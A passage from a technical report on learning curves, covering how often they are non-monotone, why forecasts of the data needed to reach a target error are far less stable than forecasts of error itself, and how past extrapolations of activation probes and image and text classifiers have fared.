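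But Checkervarty did not establish the cause. In a related experiment with adversarially written data, neither removing the conversations that were easiest to classify by their words alone nor rebalancing the mix of conversation formats changed performance. Checkervarty did not try these changes on the dataset that produced the falling curve, but the result is some evidence against the simplest version of the style explanation, in which individual words reveal the class.

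### How common ill-behaved curves are

Yan, Mohr and Viering built *LCDB 1.1* to measure this. They trained 28 learning methods on 265 datasets of tabular data, starting with 16 examples and increasing the training set by about 9% at a time. They repeated the training 25 times at each size, using different random splits.

To test whether a curve was monotone, they found the pair of training-set sizes with the largest rise in mean error from the smaller to the larger, and ran a paired t-test on the 25 repeats. The largest of many differences will often look significant by chance, so they divided the 5% significance threshold by the number of pairs. A curve with 50 sizes has 1,225 pairs, so a rise counted only if its p-value was below 0.00004. For convexity, they tested the point furthest above a line between two others and divided the threshold by the number of triples. Both tests are so strict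 that they miss small violations.

Without feature scaling, 11.1% of the curves on a curated subset of 72 datasets were significantly non-monotone, 10.3% were non-convex, and 14.3% were one or both (14.4% on all 265 datasets). The same tests found 8.1% in the previous version of the database, which measured a quarter as many training-set sizes. On the curated subset, 4.4% of the curves had peaks, and 7.1% had significantly higher error at the largest size than at some smaller size. The latter is the database's definition of a dip, though some of these curves might recover with more data.

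A few methods produce most of the ill-behaved curves. The table gives the share of ill-behaved curves on all 265 datasets. Min-max scaling maps each feature to the range from 0 to 1, and standardising gives it a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

| Method | No scaling | Min-max scaling | Standardised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, sigmoid kernel | 58.1% | 55.5% | 42.6% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 37.7% | 37.7% | 37.7% |
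| Multilayer perceptron | 27.9% | 26.8% | 16.6% |
| Least squares with L2 penalty (ridge) | 17.0% | 4.2% | 17.7% |
| Linear support vector machine | 5.7% | 3.4% | 5.3% |
| Logistic regression | 5.3% | 1.9% | 4.9% |
| Random forest | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |

A quarter of the curves for linear discriminant analysis, a close relative of unregularised least squares, had a peak, usually where the number of examples was about equal to the number of features. Ridge peaked on 10.6% of the datasets and logistic regression on 1.5%. The ridge classifier used a default penalty, which may have been too weak for many datasets. Min-max scaling removed nearly all the peaks, probably because it shrinks most features, which gives the same penalty more effect.

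Feature scaling made little difference to most methods and made a few worse. Many of the multilayer perceptron's peaks came from how the software divides data into batches. With a batch size of 200 and 401 examples, the last batch contains only one example, which can disrupt training. These peaks occurred at the same training-set sizes on different datasets and disappeared once the features were standardised.

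The overall share of 14% is not the probability that a probe's curve will be ill-behaved, because the study used tabular data instead of activations, measured error rate instead of AUROC, and left the methods' settings untuned. The methods most similar to a linear probe, logistic regression and the linear support vector machine, had ill-behaved curves about 5% of the time, which the tests could produce by chance in the worst case.

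Learning curves that are non-monotone or non-convex are much harder to fit. Yan, Mohr and Viering fitted three four-constant formulas, including a power law. The power law's typical squared error was more than ten times as large on non-monotone curves as on monotone ones, and the gap between non-convex and convex curves was similar. The other two formulas showed much the same pattern. These errors were measured on the points used for fitting, before any extrapolation. One of the three, the Morgan-Mercer-Flodin formula, can reproduce a sudden drop, but none can reproduce a peak or a dip.

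### Methods that never get worse

A team can prevent some of these failures by keeping the old component when a new one is no better. *Making Learners (More) Monotone* (2019) presents an algorithm that does this. Each time the training set grows, the algorithm trains a new classifier, compares it with the current one on validation data, and switches only if a statistical test finds the new one significantly better. The resulting learning curve is monotone with high probability. However, some examples go to validation instead of training, and the algorithm may take longer to adopt real improvements.

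*A universally consistent learning rule with a universally monotone error* (2021) constructs a classifier whose expected error never rises with more data, whatever the data source, and which still reaches the lowest possible error in the end. This disproved a conjecture in a 1996 textbook that no such classifier exists. Viering and Loog also report a later proof that any classification method can be converted into one whose expected error rate never rises.

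These guarantees assume that future cases come from the same source as the data. With synthetic validation data, the algorithm could have replaced Llama's 80-example instruction probe with the worse 590-example one. It would probably have kept the 80-example probe if it had enough validation data like the test conversations, but the other 510 examples would still not have been useful.

### What a partial curve can and cannot reveal

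A partial curve can show that performance is already getting worse, if repeated draws confirm the decline. It can also show gains that grow with each doubling of the data, which suggests that the fastest improvement may be still to come. If performance drops at one dataset size and recovers at the next, the team should check the batch size. Scoring the same probes on both synthetic and real test cases can reveal overfitting to synthetic data, because the two curves diverge.

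The least-squares peak is easier to predict from the number of weights than from the learning curve. In the example above, the unregularised error falls smoothly up to 1,792 examples. A team that stopped there would have no reason, from the curve alone, to expect an error eighty times as large at 3,600 examples. It could still predict the peak if it considered that the probe had 3,584 weights and no penalty.

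A dip does not show in the earlier part of a learning curve. The instruction probe trained on Llama's data had an ordinary learning curve up to 80 examples. A power law fitted to its errors at 30 and 80 examples predicts an AUROC of 0.86 at 590 examples, but the measured AUROC was 0.71.

A flat stretch in a learning curve doesn't show whether more data will help. With general-prompt data from GPT-OSS-120B, the instruction probes scored between 0.54 and 0.56 from 10 to 110 examples, then climbed to 0.665 at 590. When Checkervarty read activations from the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B instead, instruction probes gained only 0.06 between 10 and 590 examples, even with the detailed prompt.

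## Why is the amount of data harder to predict than the performance?

If a fitted learning curve is slightly too high or too low, the error it predicts is still nearly right. But where the curve is almost flat, the same small mistake can greatly change the estimate of how many examples are needed to reach the target error.

### Solving the curve for n

Take the power law with a floor, E(n) = c + a·n^(−b). Setting E(n) equal to the target error E* and solving for n gives

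n = (a/(E* − c))^(1/b).

The denominator is the gap between the target and the floor, which is often small. The power 1/b then magnifies any mistake in it, since 1/b is 2 when b = 0.5 and 10 when b = 0.1. In logarithms, ln n = (ln a − ln(E* − c))/b, so a small error d in the floor changes ln n by about

d/(b·(E* − c)).

Suppose a = 1, b = 0.5, c = 0.05 and the target is 0.06. The gap is 0.01, so the probe needs (1/0.01)² = 10,000 examples. With a and b held fixed, a floor of 0.045 lowers the requirement to about 4,400, and a floor of 0.055 raises it to 40,000. With a floor of 0.06, no number of examples is enough. The approximation gives a factor of 2.7 in both directions, but the requirement actually falls by a factor of 2.25 or rises by a factor of 4, because lowering the floor widens the gap and raising it narrows the gap.

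The estimate depends much less on the floor when the target is less ambitious. For a target of 0.10, floors of 0.045, 0.05 and 0.055 give estimates of 330, 400 and 490 examples.

Mistakes in the other constants matter too. In the same example, using 0.45 instead of 0.5 for the exponent b raises the estimated requirement from 10,000 to about 28,000. Overestimating a by 10% raises the estimate by 21%, but the same mistake would multiply it by 2.6 if b were 0.1.

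Inverting the Hill curve with g = 1 gives n = h·(e₀ − E*)/(E* − c), which has the same gap, E* − c, in the denominator. Inverting the exponential gives n = s·ln(a/(E* − c)), so halving the gap adds only 0.69·s examples.

The problem also appears in real data. Mahmood, Lucas and colleagues fitted curves using 600,000 images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The curves' predictions of accuracy at 900,000 images were off by 1 to 6 percentage points, but their estimates of how much data was needed were off by 120,000 to 310,000 images.

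### Why the constants shift while the curve stays put

Changing only the floor moves the whole curve up or down, which a team with precise measurements would notice. But a fit also changes a and b, which largely cancels the effect at the measured sizes. Suppose the team has measured the probe above, without noise, at 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 examples. The table shows four curves that pass close to those five points.

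| Floor c | a | b | Largest miss at the five sizes | Predicted error at 10,000 examples | Examples needed for an error of 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.045 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.0010 | 0.058 | 7,500 |
| 0.050 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.060 | 10,000 |
| 0.055 | 1.27 | 0.56 | 0.0013 | 0.062 | 19,700 |
| 0.060 | 1.52 | 0.61 | 0.0019 | 0.066 | never reached |

The predicted errors at 10,000 examples differ by less than 0.01, but the data requirement ranges from 7,500 examples to infinity. These curves would be hard to tell apart with real measurements. Wu and Wei's fits missed their measured probe errors by a root-mean-square 0.017, even with a separate half-gain size for each model.

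Image classifiers show the same pattern. In *Learning Curves for Analysis of Deep Networks*, Hoiem, Gupta and colleagues (2020) trained only the last layer of an image network on top of frozen features, which is much like training a linear probe. The network had to tell 100 kinds of object apart, with 25 to 400 training images of each. Fitting all five training-set sizes with a free exponent gave an error floor of 13.5% and an exponent of 0.22. Fitting only the three largest sizes with the exponent fixed at 0.5 gave a floor of 23.05%. Yet at 400 images per kind, the two curves give nearly the same error, 28.63% and 28.65%.

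Reaching 24% error would take about 2,100 images per kind according to the first curve and 13,900 according to the second. Reaching 23% would take 3,300 according to the first, while the second never falls that low. All these estimates exceed 1,600 images per kind, which Hoiem and colleagues considered the limit of accurate extrapolation from such data. For two other networks, the fitted floor was negative, which is impossible for an error rate.

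Hoiem and colleagues also simulated 100 sets of four noisy measurements for one network and fitted a curve to each. The fitted error at the largest measured training-set size stayed stable, but the error floor varied widely. They therefore compared networks by the height and slope of the curve at a chosen size instead of by its constants. That works for comparing networks, but not for forecasting how much data is needed to reach an error near the floor, because that amount depends on the floor.

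Later work on language models found the same weakness in curves over model size and computing power. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) compared independent fits, each based on 128 training runs. The fits agreed near the data but had very different floors, and the paper concludes that estimates of the floor are unreliable until the curve begins to level off.

Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, generated ten artificial measurements with 2% noise from a slightly bent curve and found two power laws with floors that fitted them almost equally well. At 300 times the largest measured amount of computing power, the two curves' estimates of the computing power needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 74.6. The predicted loss was much less uncertain. Every fit within 1% of the best put it between 0.12 and 0.24.

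### Measuring the curve

The training set sizes should grow by a constant factor. With 1,600 labelled examples, doubling from 100 to 1,600 gives five sizes that span a factor of 16, whereas five equal steps of 320 span only a factor of five. Wu and Wei increased the number of labels by a factor of about 3.2 at each step. Mahmood, Lucas and colleagues used equal steps, which puts most of the points where the curve changes least.

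A team can draw nested training sets, where each larger set contains all the smaller ones. This imitates how a collection grows, but it makes the curve look smoother than it should, and if the first hundred examples are unrepresentative, they affect every point. Hoiem and colleagues split their data into non-overlapping sets: 16 sets of 25 images per class, 8 of 50, 4 of 100, 2 of 200 and 1 of 400. This makes the repeats at each size independent, but leaves only one set at the largest size.

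Repeated random draws are a third option. For clinical prediction models, Dayimu, Simidjievski and colleagues (2023), in *Sample size determination via learning-type curves*, drew 100 samples at each of up to 50 sizes. As in the synthetic-data experiment, such draws become nearly identical near the size of the whole pool, so the largest size, which matters most for extrapolation, looks more certain than it is. They also split every sample into 70% for training and 30% for testing, so a sample of 50 patients left only 15 for the test. A fixed test set, such as Wu and Wei's, avoids this extra noise at small sizes. Its own sampling error is the same for every repeat, however, so only a larger test set reduces it. (A test set that is large enough for AUROC may still be too small to measure a very low false-positive rate.)

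Each repeat should also use a new random seed for training, and the team should tune the probe by the same procedure at every training set size. Wu and Wei chose their linear probe's layer and one of eight penalties separately for each training set. A penalty chosen only on a small training set could suit larger ones badly and create a false floor.

### Fitting the curve

A fit should give more weight to more reliable points. Hoiem and colleagues modelled the variance of a measured error as σ₀² + s²/n, where σ₀² comes from randomness in training and s²/n from the choice of n examples. They weighted each measurement by the inverse of this variance and divided by the number of repeats, so that the 16 runs at the smallest size would not outweigh the single run at the largest. When they predicted the error at 400 images per class from smaller sizes, their predictions were typically off by 0.85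 percentage points with these weights and 1.26 with no weighting.

Whether we fit the error or its logarithm also affects how much weight each point gets. An ordinary fit to the error suits noise of constant size, and a fit to the logarithm suits noise proportional to the error. Sampling noise from the test set usually lies in between. With 1,000 test cases, an error rate of 0.20 has a standard error of 0.013, and an error rate of 0.05 has one of 0.007. The noise halves while the error falls to a quarter, so a log fit gives the low points too much weight and an ordinary fit gives them too little. Weights based on the measured variance solve this on either scale. Mlodozeniec and Frei report that log fits extrapolated better for language models, though they base this on experience rather than a formal test.

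Most fitting software starts from a guess at the constants and improves it step by step, so it can stop at a poor solution. Kim (2022), in *Different approaches to fitting and extrapolating the learning curve*, found that formulas with two constants needed fewer than five starting guesses to reach their best fit, while those with four needed more than ten. For formulas with five constants, Mlodozeniec and Frei found that a standard procedure with 3,125 starting guesses still ended 2% to 180% above the lowest possible fitting loss. *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (2025) adds that the choice of fitting algorithm and loss function can change the result substantially.

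The power law with a floor is simpler to fit because, once the exponent b is fixed, ordinary linear regression gives a and c. Hoiem and colleagues tried exponents from 0.01 to 0.99 and kept the best, with a mild preference for 0.5. It also helps to rule out impossible curves. Kim penalized predicted errors below 0 or above 1 at larger dataset sizes, and the extrapolations improved.

A team should record these choices along with the result, because they affect the forecast. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, provides a checklist for this. Only 19 of the 42 papers it checked for analysis code had any.

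### An interval for the number of examples

The simplest way to get an interval is the bootstrap. The team resamples its repeated runs with replacement at each dataset size, fits a curve to the new averages, and solves for n, the amount of data needed to reach the target. After a thousand rounds, the 5th and 95th percentiles of n form a 90% interval. In some rounds the fitted floor will be at or above the target, which makes n infinite. The team should keep these rounds and report how many there were, because dropping them would make the forecast too optimistic. It should also report the median rather than the mean, since a single infinite value makes the mean infinite.

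The resulting intervals for the amount of data can be very lopsided. If the estimated floor of 0.05 for the earlier probe (a = 1, b = 0.5) has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.005, the 90% interval for the probe's error at 10,000 examples is 0.052 to 0.068. The 90% interval for the number of examples needed to reach an error of 0.06 is 3,000 to about 320,000, and there is a 2% chance that no amount of data will be enough.

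The bootstrap works poorly with few runs per size. With three, the resampled averages vary about 18% too little, and with one they do not vary at all.

A Bayesian fit starts with a prior distribution for each constant and updates it with the measurements. The team then draws many plausible curves from the updated distributions and solves each for n. This works with few runs, but if the curve has not begun to level off, the upper end of the interval for n depends mostly on the prior for the floor.

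The prior can come from related data. Dayimu and colleagues used a breast cancer study with 1,978 patients to help extrapolate from small samples of another study. In the simpler version of their method, they took a and b from the large study and estimated only the floor from the small samples. They recommend this whenever related data exist. For a probe, data from an older harm area could serve the same purpose, but the forecast will be wrong if that area's curve has a different shape.

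Dayimu and colleagues also used a Gaussian process, which lets the true curve deviate from a power law. The deviations at sizes nᵢ and nⱼ have covariance φ²·exp(−ρ·(nᵢ − nⱼ)²), so they are similar at nearby sizes. The constant φ sets how large the deviations are, and ρ sets how quickly they become unrelated as the sizes move apart. They found the Gaussian process more robust than a single least-squares curve. But far beyond the measured sizes, the covariance with the data falls toward zero, and the central forecast returns to the power law.

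Mlodozeniec and Frei instead compute the full range of predictions from all fits nearly as good as the best. Their algorithm divides the possible values of the formula's constants into boxes, discards every box that cannot contain a good enough fit, and splits the rest. For a formula with three constants, computing each end of the range took at most 45 seconds. The range has no probability attached, and the method treats the measurements as exact, so it complements a bootstrap over runs but doesn't replace it.

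### Why a narrow interval can be wrong

Every round of a bootstrap uses the same formula, so if the formula is wrong, more repeats only narrow the interval around the wrong answer. In the earlier slow-start example, where a power law predicted a requirement of 680,000 instead of 9,000, thousands of repeats would only have narrowed the interval around 680,000.

Wu and Wei's intervals illustrate this on real probes. One constant in their formula sets how quickly the error approaches its floor, and for a given floor, the amount of data needed is proportional to that constant. For the Qwen2.5 models it was 3,427, with a 90% bootstrap interval of 3,053 to 3,879. When they refitted the formula to smaller groups of neighbouring model sizes, the constant ranged from 2,171 to 5,055. The formula also missed one measured probe error by 0.115. The bootstrap interval doesn't account for either problem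 because it comes from resampling the seeds.

Other published intervals account for even less of the uncertainty. *Data Density Scaling Laws for Image Self-Distillation* (2026) computes its intervals by resampling the held-out cases while keeping the fitted curves fixed, so they leave out the variation from training seeds and the uncertainty in the fit. The forecast band in *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) is valid only if the floor is known and the power law is correct.

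A partial remedy is to solve several formulas for n, the amount of data, and report the smallest and largest answers, as Mahmood, Lucas and colleagues did with eight. This range covers errors from choosing among those formulas, but the amount actually needed may still fall outside it if none of them can describe the curve.

### Hiding the largest sizes

A team can test its forecasting method on data it already has by setting aside the results at the largest dataset sizes, fitting a curve to the rest and predicting the results it set aside. Kim scored extrapolations this way. In one of Kim's examples, the curve that fit the early points more closely predicted the later ones less accurately, so checking how well a curve fits cannot replace this test.

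The test should cover the data requirement as well as the error. The team takes the error measured at a hidden size as its target, solves the fitted curve for n and compares the answer with the true size. The invented probe from the earlier sections had an error of 0.10 with 1,600 examples. The four formulas fitted to its errors up to 400 examples give these results:

| Formula | Predicted error at 1,600 examples | Predicted examples for an error of 0.10 |
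|---|---|---|
| Power law | 0.090 | 1,200 |
| Power law with floor | 0.100 | 1,600 |
| Hill curve | 0.111 | 6,200 |
| Exponential | 0.137 | never reached |

The power law and the Hill curve predict the error with similar accuracy, missing by 0.010 and 0.011, so a team that checked only those predictions would rate them about equally. But the power law underestimates the data requirement by a quarter, while the Hill curve overestimates it almost fourfold.

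The test should extrapolate by the same factor as the real forecast. A team with 1,600 examples that wants to predict the error at 12,800, eight times as many, should fit only the sizes up to 200 and hide the larger ones, because predicting from 800 to 1,600 is much easier. The test is harsh because the shorter curve gives less information about the floor. It also leaves few points to fit, which is another reason to start measuring at small sizes.

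If the team uses the hidden points to choose a formula, those points no longer give a fair estimate of the formula's accuracy, and the team needs to test it at another size. Writing the forecast down before measuring, as Wu and Wei did for each larger model, prevents the team from adjusting the method after seeing the result. A forecast that passes the test can still fail with more data. The instruction probe trained on Llama's conversations improved steadily up to 80 examples and then got worse, so hiding its result at 80 would not have revealed the decline.

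## How accurate have extrapolated learning curves been?

Outside AI safety, extrapolated learning curves have often predicted performance to within one or two percentage points. Few studies have also checked predictions of how many examples would be needed. Two that did, both in image recognition, found errors ranging from almost nothing to more than a thousandfold.

Most tests that vary the number of labelled examples date from before 2025 and used smaller models than today's. They are still the most direct evidence, because newer tests mostly forecast how a model improves with computing power.

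### Early tests on medical data

*Predicting sample size required for classification performance* (Figueroa, Zeng-Treitler and colleagues, 2012) tested whether the start of a learning curve could predict how many labels a classifier needs. The researchers trained linear classifiers on two datasets of sentences from hospital discharge summaries, one to tell smokers from non-smokers and the other to tell past smokers from current ones. They also used a standard dataset of wave shapes. They picked training examples from each of the three datasets in four ways, one of them random, which gave 12 learning curves.

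They fitted a power law with a floor to the first five training-set sizes, up to 80 examples, and predicted the accuracy at larger sizes. They repeated the forecast each time they added another 16 examples, making 568 forecasts in all. The average error fell below one percentage point once the fit used between 80 and 560 examples, depending on the curve. For the smoker task with randomly picked examples, the error averaged 1.2 points over all the fits but reached 11.4 points in the worst one.

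These curves were unusually smooth because each point was the average of 100 training runs. For the smoker task, the runs could draw on about 6,000 labelled sentences. A team with only 80 labelled examples can't draw on a pool that large, so its points would be noisier and its forecasts probably worse.

Figueroa and colleagues also describe two earlier tests. In 2003, Mukherjee and colleagues used gene-activity datasets with 53 to 280 samples, and their forecasts of the classification error were off by 1 to 7 percentage points. In 2004, Boonyanunta and Zeephongsekul used datasets of about 1,000 examples, and their forecasts were generally off by less than one point.

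All these errors are in performance, not in the number of examples needed.

### Neural networks in 2017

Hestness and colleagues extended the evidence to deep learning, using training sets that varied in size by a factor of 100 to 1,000. They mostly fitted curves to existing measurements instead of predicting new ones. For two translation models of fixed size, a power law with a floor fitted the measured errors to within 0.6%.

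At the largest training sets, many of their models did worse than the trend predicted. Some were too small to benefit from more data. A speech recogniser with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at about 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million at about 860 hours. The language models fell behind because larger training sets needed different training settings. Raising the batch size and learning rate usually closed much of the gap. So a forecast can fail because the team doesn't enlarge or retune the component as its data grows.

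Their word-prediction models had very shallow learning curves, with an exponent of 0.066. If a curve follows a power law with that exponent and no floor, a fit that is 1% too low underestimates the data needed by 14%.

### Forecasts from half the data and from a tenth

In 2022, Mahmood, Lucas and colleagues measured errors in predictions of both performance and the amount of data needed on seven computer-vision tasks. They fitted four formulas to the scores at small training-set sizes and predicted the scores up to the full dataset. The formulas, each with three constants, were a power law, a logarithm (which never levels off), and an arctan and an algebraic root (which both level off).

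The table gives the root-mean-square error of two of the formulas, in points on a 100-point scale. The shorter fits used 10% of each dataset, except for VOC, which used 20%.

| Task | Power law from 10% | Arctan from 10% | Power law from 50% | Arctan from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, image classification | 39.0 | 8.0 | 6.0 | 0.4 |
| CIFAR-100, image classification | 34.4 | 13.3 | 5.5 | 0.7 |
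| ImageNet, image classification | 23.9 | 3.2 | 5.1 | 0.7 |
| VOC, object detection | 4.7 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| nuScenes, 3-D object detection | 6.6 | 13.4 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| BDD100K, labelling regions of road scenes | 9.9 | 8.1 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| nuScenes, mapping roads from above | 2.8 | 2.3 | 0.4 | 2.4 |

With half the data, at least one formula came within a point on every task, and all four came within about five points on ImageNet. With a tenth of the data, the formulas diverged, and the algebraic root was off by 60 points on ImageNet.

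Mahmood, Lucas and colleagues then simulated data collection for a range of target scores, again starting from a tenth of the data (a fifth for VOC). On five of the six tasks they report, a single power-law forecast was only 43% to 58% of the amount of data needed at the target score where it did worst. Forecasts from the logarithm and the algebraic root were also too low.

The arctan curve usually overestimated the data needed, by up to five times on CIFAR-100, ImageNet and VOC and by more than ten times on the nuScenes mapping task. But even this curve underestimated on 3-D object detection, where its estimate for the worst target was only 39% of the data needed.

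The formula that best predicts performance can be the worst at predicting how much data is needed. Reaching 67% accuracy on ImageNet takes about 900,000 images. Of four formulas fitted to 125,000 images, the arctan predicted accuracy with the smallest error, but its estimate of the data needed was about 4.5 million images. The other three gave estimates close to the right amount. Even with 600,000 images, the estimates were off by up to about a third of the requirement.

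The arctan and power-law formulas probably err in opposite directions because they level off differently. The gap between an arctan curve and its plateau shrinks as 1/n, so the curve flattens early and reaches a target just below the plateau only at very large n. A power law with a small exponent keeps climbing after the real curve has started to flatten.

Using several formulas gave a range that often contained the true requirement but could be very wide. For 3-D object detection, the smallest and largest of eight forecasts made from a tenth of the data bracketed the true requirement 88% of the time, but the forecasts ranged from 0.56 to 31 times the amount needed. Collecting data in stages and aiming above the target made the forecasts more useful.

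### Forecasts from a few images per class

In 2023, Jain and colleagues found the opposite bias when extrapolating from much less data. They fine-tuned ImageNet-trained image networks on 16 classification datasets. For most of these, they fitted the curve to accuracies measured with one to five training images per class and predicted the accuracy up to the full dataset.

The power law was off by 9.2 percentage points on average and the arctan by 9.3. The piecewise law, which allows for a slow start, was off by 5.8. With the best switching point, chosen in hindsight, it would have been off by 3.8, so about 2 points of its error came from not knowing where the slow start ends. On ten object-detection datasets, the piecewise law reduced the average error from 3.6 points to 2.4.

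The table shows, for some of the datasets, how these errors affected forecasts of the amount of data needed. The target was the accuracy reached with 90% of the full dataset. A value of 1 in the last two columns means a perfect forecast.

| Dataset | Accuracy error, power law | Accuracy error, piecewise law | Predicted ÷ needed data, power law | Predicted ÷ needed data, piecewise law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
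| Flowers (Decathlon) | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| EuroSAT, satellite images | 2.6 | 0.9 | over 1,000 | 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 6.7 | 0.9 | over 1,000 | 1.4 |
| Caltech256, everyday objects | 10.3 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| iCassava, plant diseases | 9.2 | 6.9 | 2.7 | 90 |
| Stanford Cars | 26.4 | 17.3 | 9.4 | 16.5 |
| FGVC Aircraft | 25.8 | 19.1 | 40 | 71 |

On EuroSAT, predicted accuracy was off by only 2.6 points on average, but the forecast of how much data was needed was more than a thousand times too high. On the last three datasets, the piecewise law predicted accuracy better than the power law but predicted the data requirement worse. (Each value is an average over three random draws, and the iCassava forecasts varied enormously between draws.) The average error over all dataset sizes is a poor guide to how accurately a curve predicts the size at which it crosses the target.

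The power law underestimated the data requirement in one study and overestimated it in the other, probably because the curves started at different stages. With five images per class, a curve is often still in its slow start, where a power law overestimates the requirement. Mahmood, Lucas and colleagues started from hundreds to more than 100,000 images. Their curves were probably past the slow start and would soon flatten, so the power law predicted that they would reach the target with less data than they needed.

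Jain and colleagues reduced the worst errors by collecting data in up to five rounds. They limited each round to sizes at which three standard deviations of the predicted accuracy was at most five points. With this limit and the piecewise law, they collected on average at most 2.3 times the data needed for each classification dataset.

They also trained only a linear classifier on the network's frozen features, which is their closest experiment to training an activation probe. In this experiment, the power law's predictions of accuracy were off by 6.2 points on average, and the piecewise law's by 4.2.

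### Forecasts for text classifiers

Chang, Rashid and colleagues got better results on text in *Revisiting Sample Size Determination in Natural Language Understanding* (2023). They trained small language models from scratch to classify film reviews, news articles and encyclopedia entries in four datasets. They measured accuracy at ten evenly spaced training-set sizes, from 1% to 10% of the data, then fitted three formulas to the results and combined them into one forecast. The forecast was off by about 0.9 percentage points for models trained on 55% to 100% of the data.

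Their other test is closer to the decision a team has to make. They estimated the dataset size at which further gains should become negligible, then compared the estimated accuracy at that size with the accuracy from all the data. The gap ranged from 2.4 to 5.6 points. It was largest on SST2, a set of film reviews, where the estimated stopping point was about 9,000 of 47,000 examples. A team that stopped there could have given up a substantial improvement. Chang and colleagues wanted to estimate how many examples a classifier needs, but they scored their forecasts only on accuracy.

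### Borrowing the shape from other learning curves

A team can also predict the rest of a learning curve from completed curves on other datasets. *LCDB 1.0*, by Mohr, Viering and colleagues, made this easier to study by providing the learning curves of 20 classification methods on 246 datasets.

*Comparing Learning Curve Extrapolation Methods in different Contexts* (Kielhöfer, 2024) used this database to compare three ways of forecasting accuracy. One fitted a Hill curve. Another rescaled the same method's curves from other datasets, took the four most similar to the curve being forecast, and averaged their values at the target size. The simplest assumed accuracy would stay at its last measured value.

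The borrowed curves did best when the target size was more than about five to ten times the largest measured size. Given a single measurement at 16 examples, they predicted the accuracy at 4,096 to within about ten points. When the measurements were closer to the target, the Hill curve was slightly more accurate. But for choosing the better of two methods, picking the one currently ahead worked better than extrapolating both with Hill curves.

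*LCDB 1.1* provided a harder test because a larger share of its curves are ill-behaved. For a bachelor's thesis, *Extrapolating Learning Curves*, Cazacu (2025) trained a neural network on 1.5 million augmented versions of the database's curves and compared it with three formulas, each with four constants. A power law with a floor and an adjustable starting point ranked first overall, the Hill curve second and the network third, by modest margins. The network ranked second when given only the first 10%, 30% or 50% of a curve.

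This is weak evidence against learned extrapolation in general, because Cazacu trained the network only on curves of one fixed length, and real curves vary in length. The results also depend on which collection of curves is used. *Learning Learning Curves* describes a method that combines similar curves from a database. This method beat formula fitting on a new database that included many unusually shaped curves.

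In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), a newer network trained on public model checkpoints predicted language models' accuracy on 66 tasks as their training progressed. Its average error was 2.0 points, compared with 3.6 for logistic curves. The network also used the models' losses on individual tokens, so part of its advantage may come from having more information.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

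*Scaling Laws For Data-Constrained Dense Retrieval* (2026) varies the number of training examples and forecasts the performance of models that search for relevant documents. When it left out each of seven training-set sizes in turn and predicted the results from the other six, the predictions were off by 2.8% on average. Five of the seven omitted sizes lay between measured ones, so this mostly tests interpolation. A harder test used results from the three smallest models, trained on at most 80,000 examples, to predict how the two largest would perform with 160,000 and 320,000. The paper describes the accuracy of these predictions as useful.

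Forecasts over computing power have extrapolated much further. *Predict before you train* (2026) fits a formula to the losses of small particle-physics models and predicts those of five larger ones. The largest used 113 times as much computing power as any model in the fit. The predictions were off by 0.26% on average and 0.66% at most. The fit used 136 combinations of model size and computing power, with the best of several runs for each.

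Scores on specific tasks are harder to predict than the loss. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), forecasts of language models' accuracy at up to 6.7 times the computing power used in the fit were off by less than three points on average. A power law did slightly better than a more flexible formula with several bends. The fit excluded runs that scored less than five points above chance because they were too noisy.

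*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) repeatedly predicts the pass rate (the share of problems solved) of the model trained with the most compute from models trained with less. The forecasts were reliable only when the largest model in the fit used at least about a hundredth of the target model's compute. Even then, the relative error in the pass rate stayed near 10%.

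*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) found that many tasks have no simple trend to extrapolate. Of the 46 tasks it re-examined, only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as language models' pretraining loss fell. On the others, scores got worse, rose before falling, jumped suddenly, were too noisy, or showed no trend.

Results on the same task could also differ between experiments. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, rose and fell in one study but followed a clean trend in another, possibly because of details such as the number of answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in a study whose models all had similar losses, but showed one in a study with a wider range of losses. Lourie and colleagues studied pretraining loss, so we can't infer from their 39% how many probes will have predictable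 learning curves.

The newer work shows that long forecasts can succeed when the measurements are smooth and numerous. It adds little evidence on how accurately data requirements can be forecast, because it tests predictions of performance rather than of the number of examples needed. The vision studies of 2022 and 2023 are still the best evidence on forecasting data requirements.

### What separated good forecasts from bad ones

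Forecasts from very small training sets usually also extrapolated further and often relied on a few noisy points, so the studies only partly separate these causes of error.

Forecasts were less accurate the further they extrapolated. On the same 16 datasets, Jain and colleagues' power law was off by 9.2 points when it started from a few images per class, 3.2 points when it started from 30% of the data, and 1.4 points from 50%. For CIFAR-10, the smallest starting set was 250 of the 50,000 images, so the forecast extrapolated by a factor of 200. *Small-Scale Experiments* reports that extrapolation worked across a factor of ten for small language models but was much less reliable beyond that.

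Figueroa and colleagues found that a useful fit needed at least five training-set sizes. For 3-D object detection, Mahmood, Lucas and colleagues had only two training-set sizes in the first 10% of the data, too few to determine a formula's three constants. The error then depended almost entirely on which formula they used, ranging from 0.8 points for the logarithm to 13.4 for the arctan.

The power law's error of 39 points on CIFAR-10 was an average over three random seeds, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Averaging 100 runs, as Figueroa and colleagues did, removes most of this noise. Giving more weight to larger training sets also reduced the average error on 11 of their 12 curves and left it unchanged on the other.

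Targets near the best performance the data allowed were the hardest to reach. On ImageNet, three of the four formulas fell short of targets of 62% and above after five rounds of data collection, even though each round added a new point to the fit.

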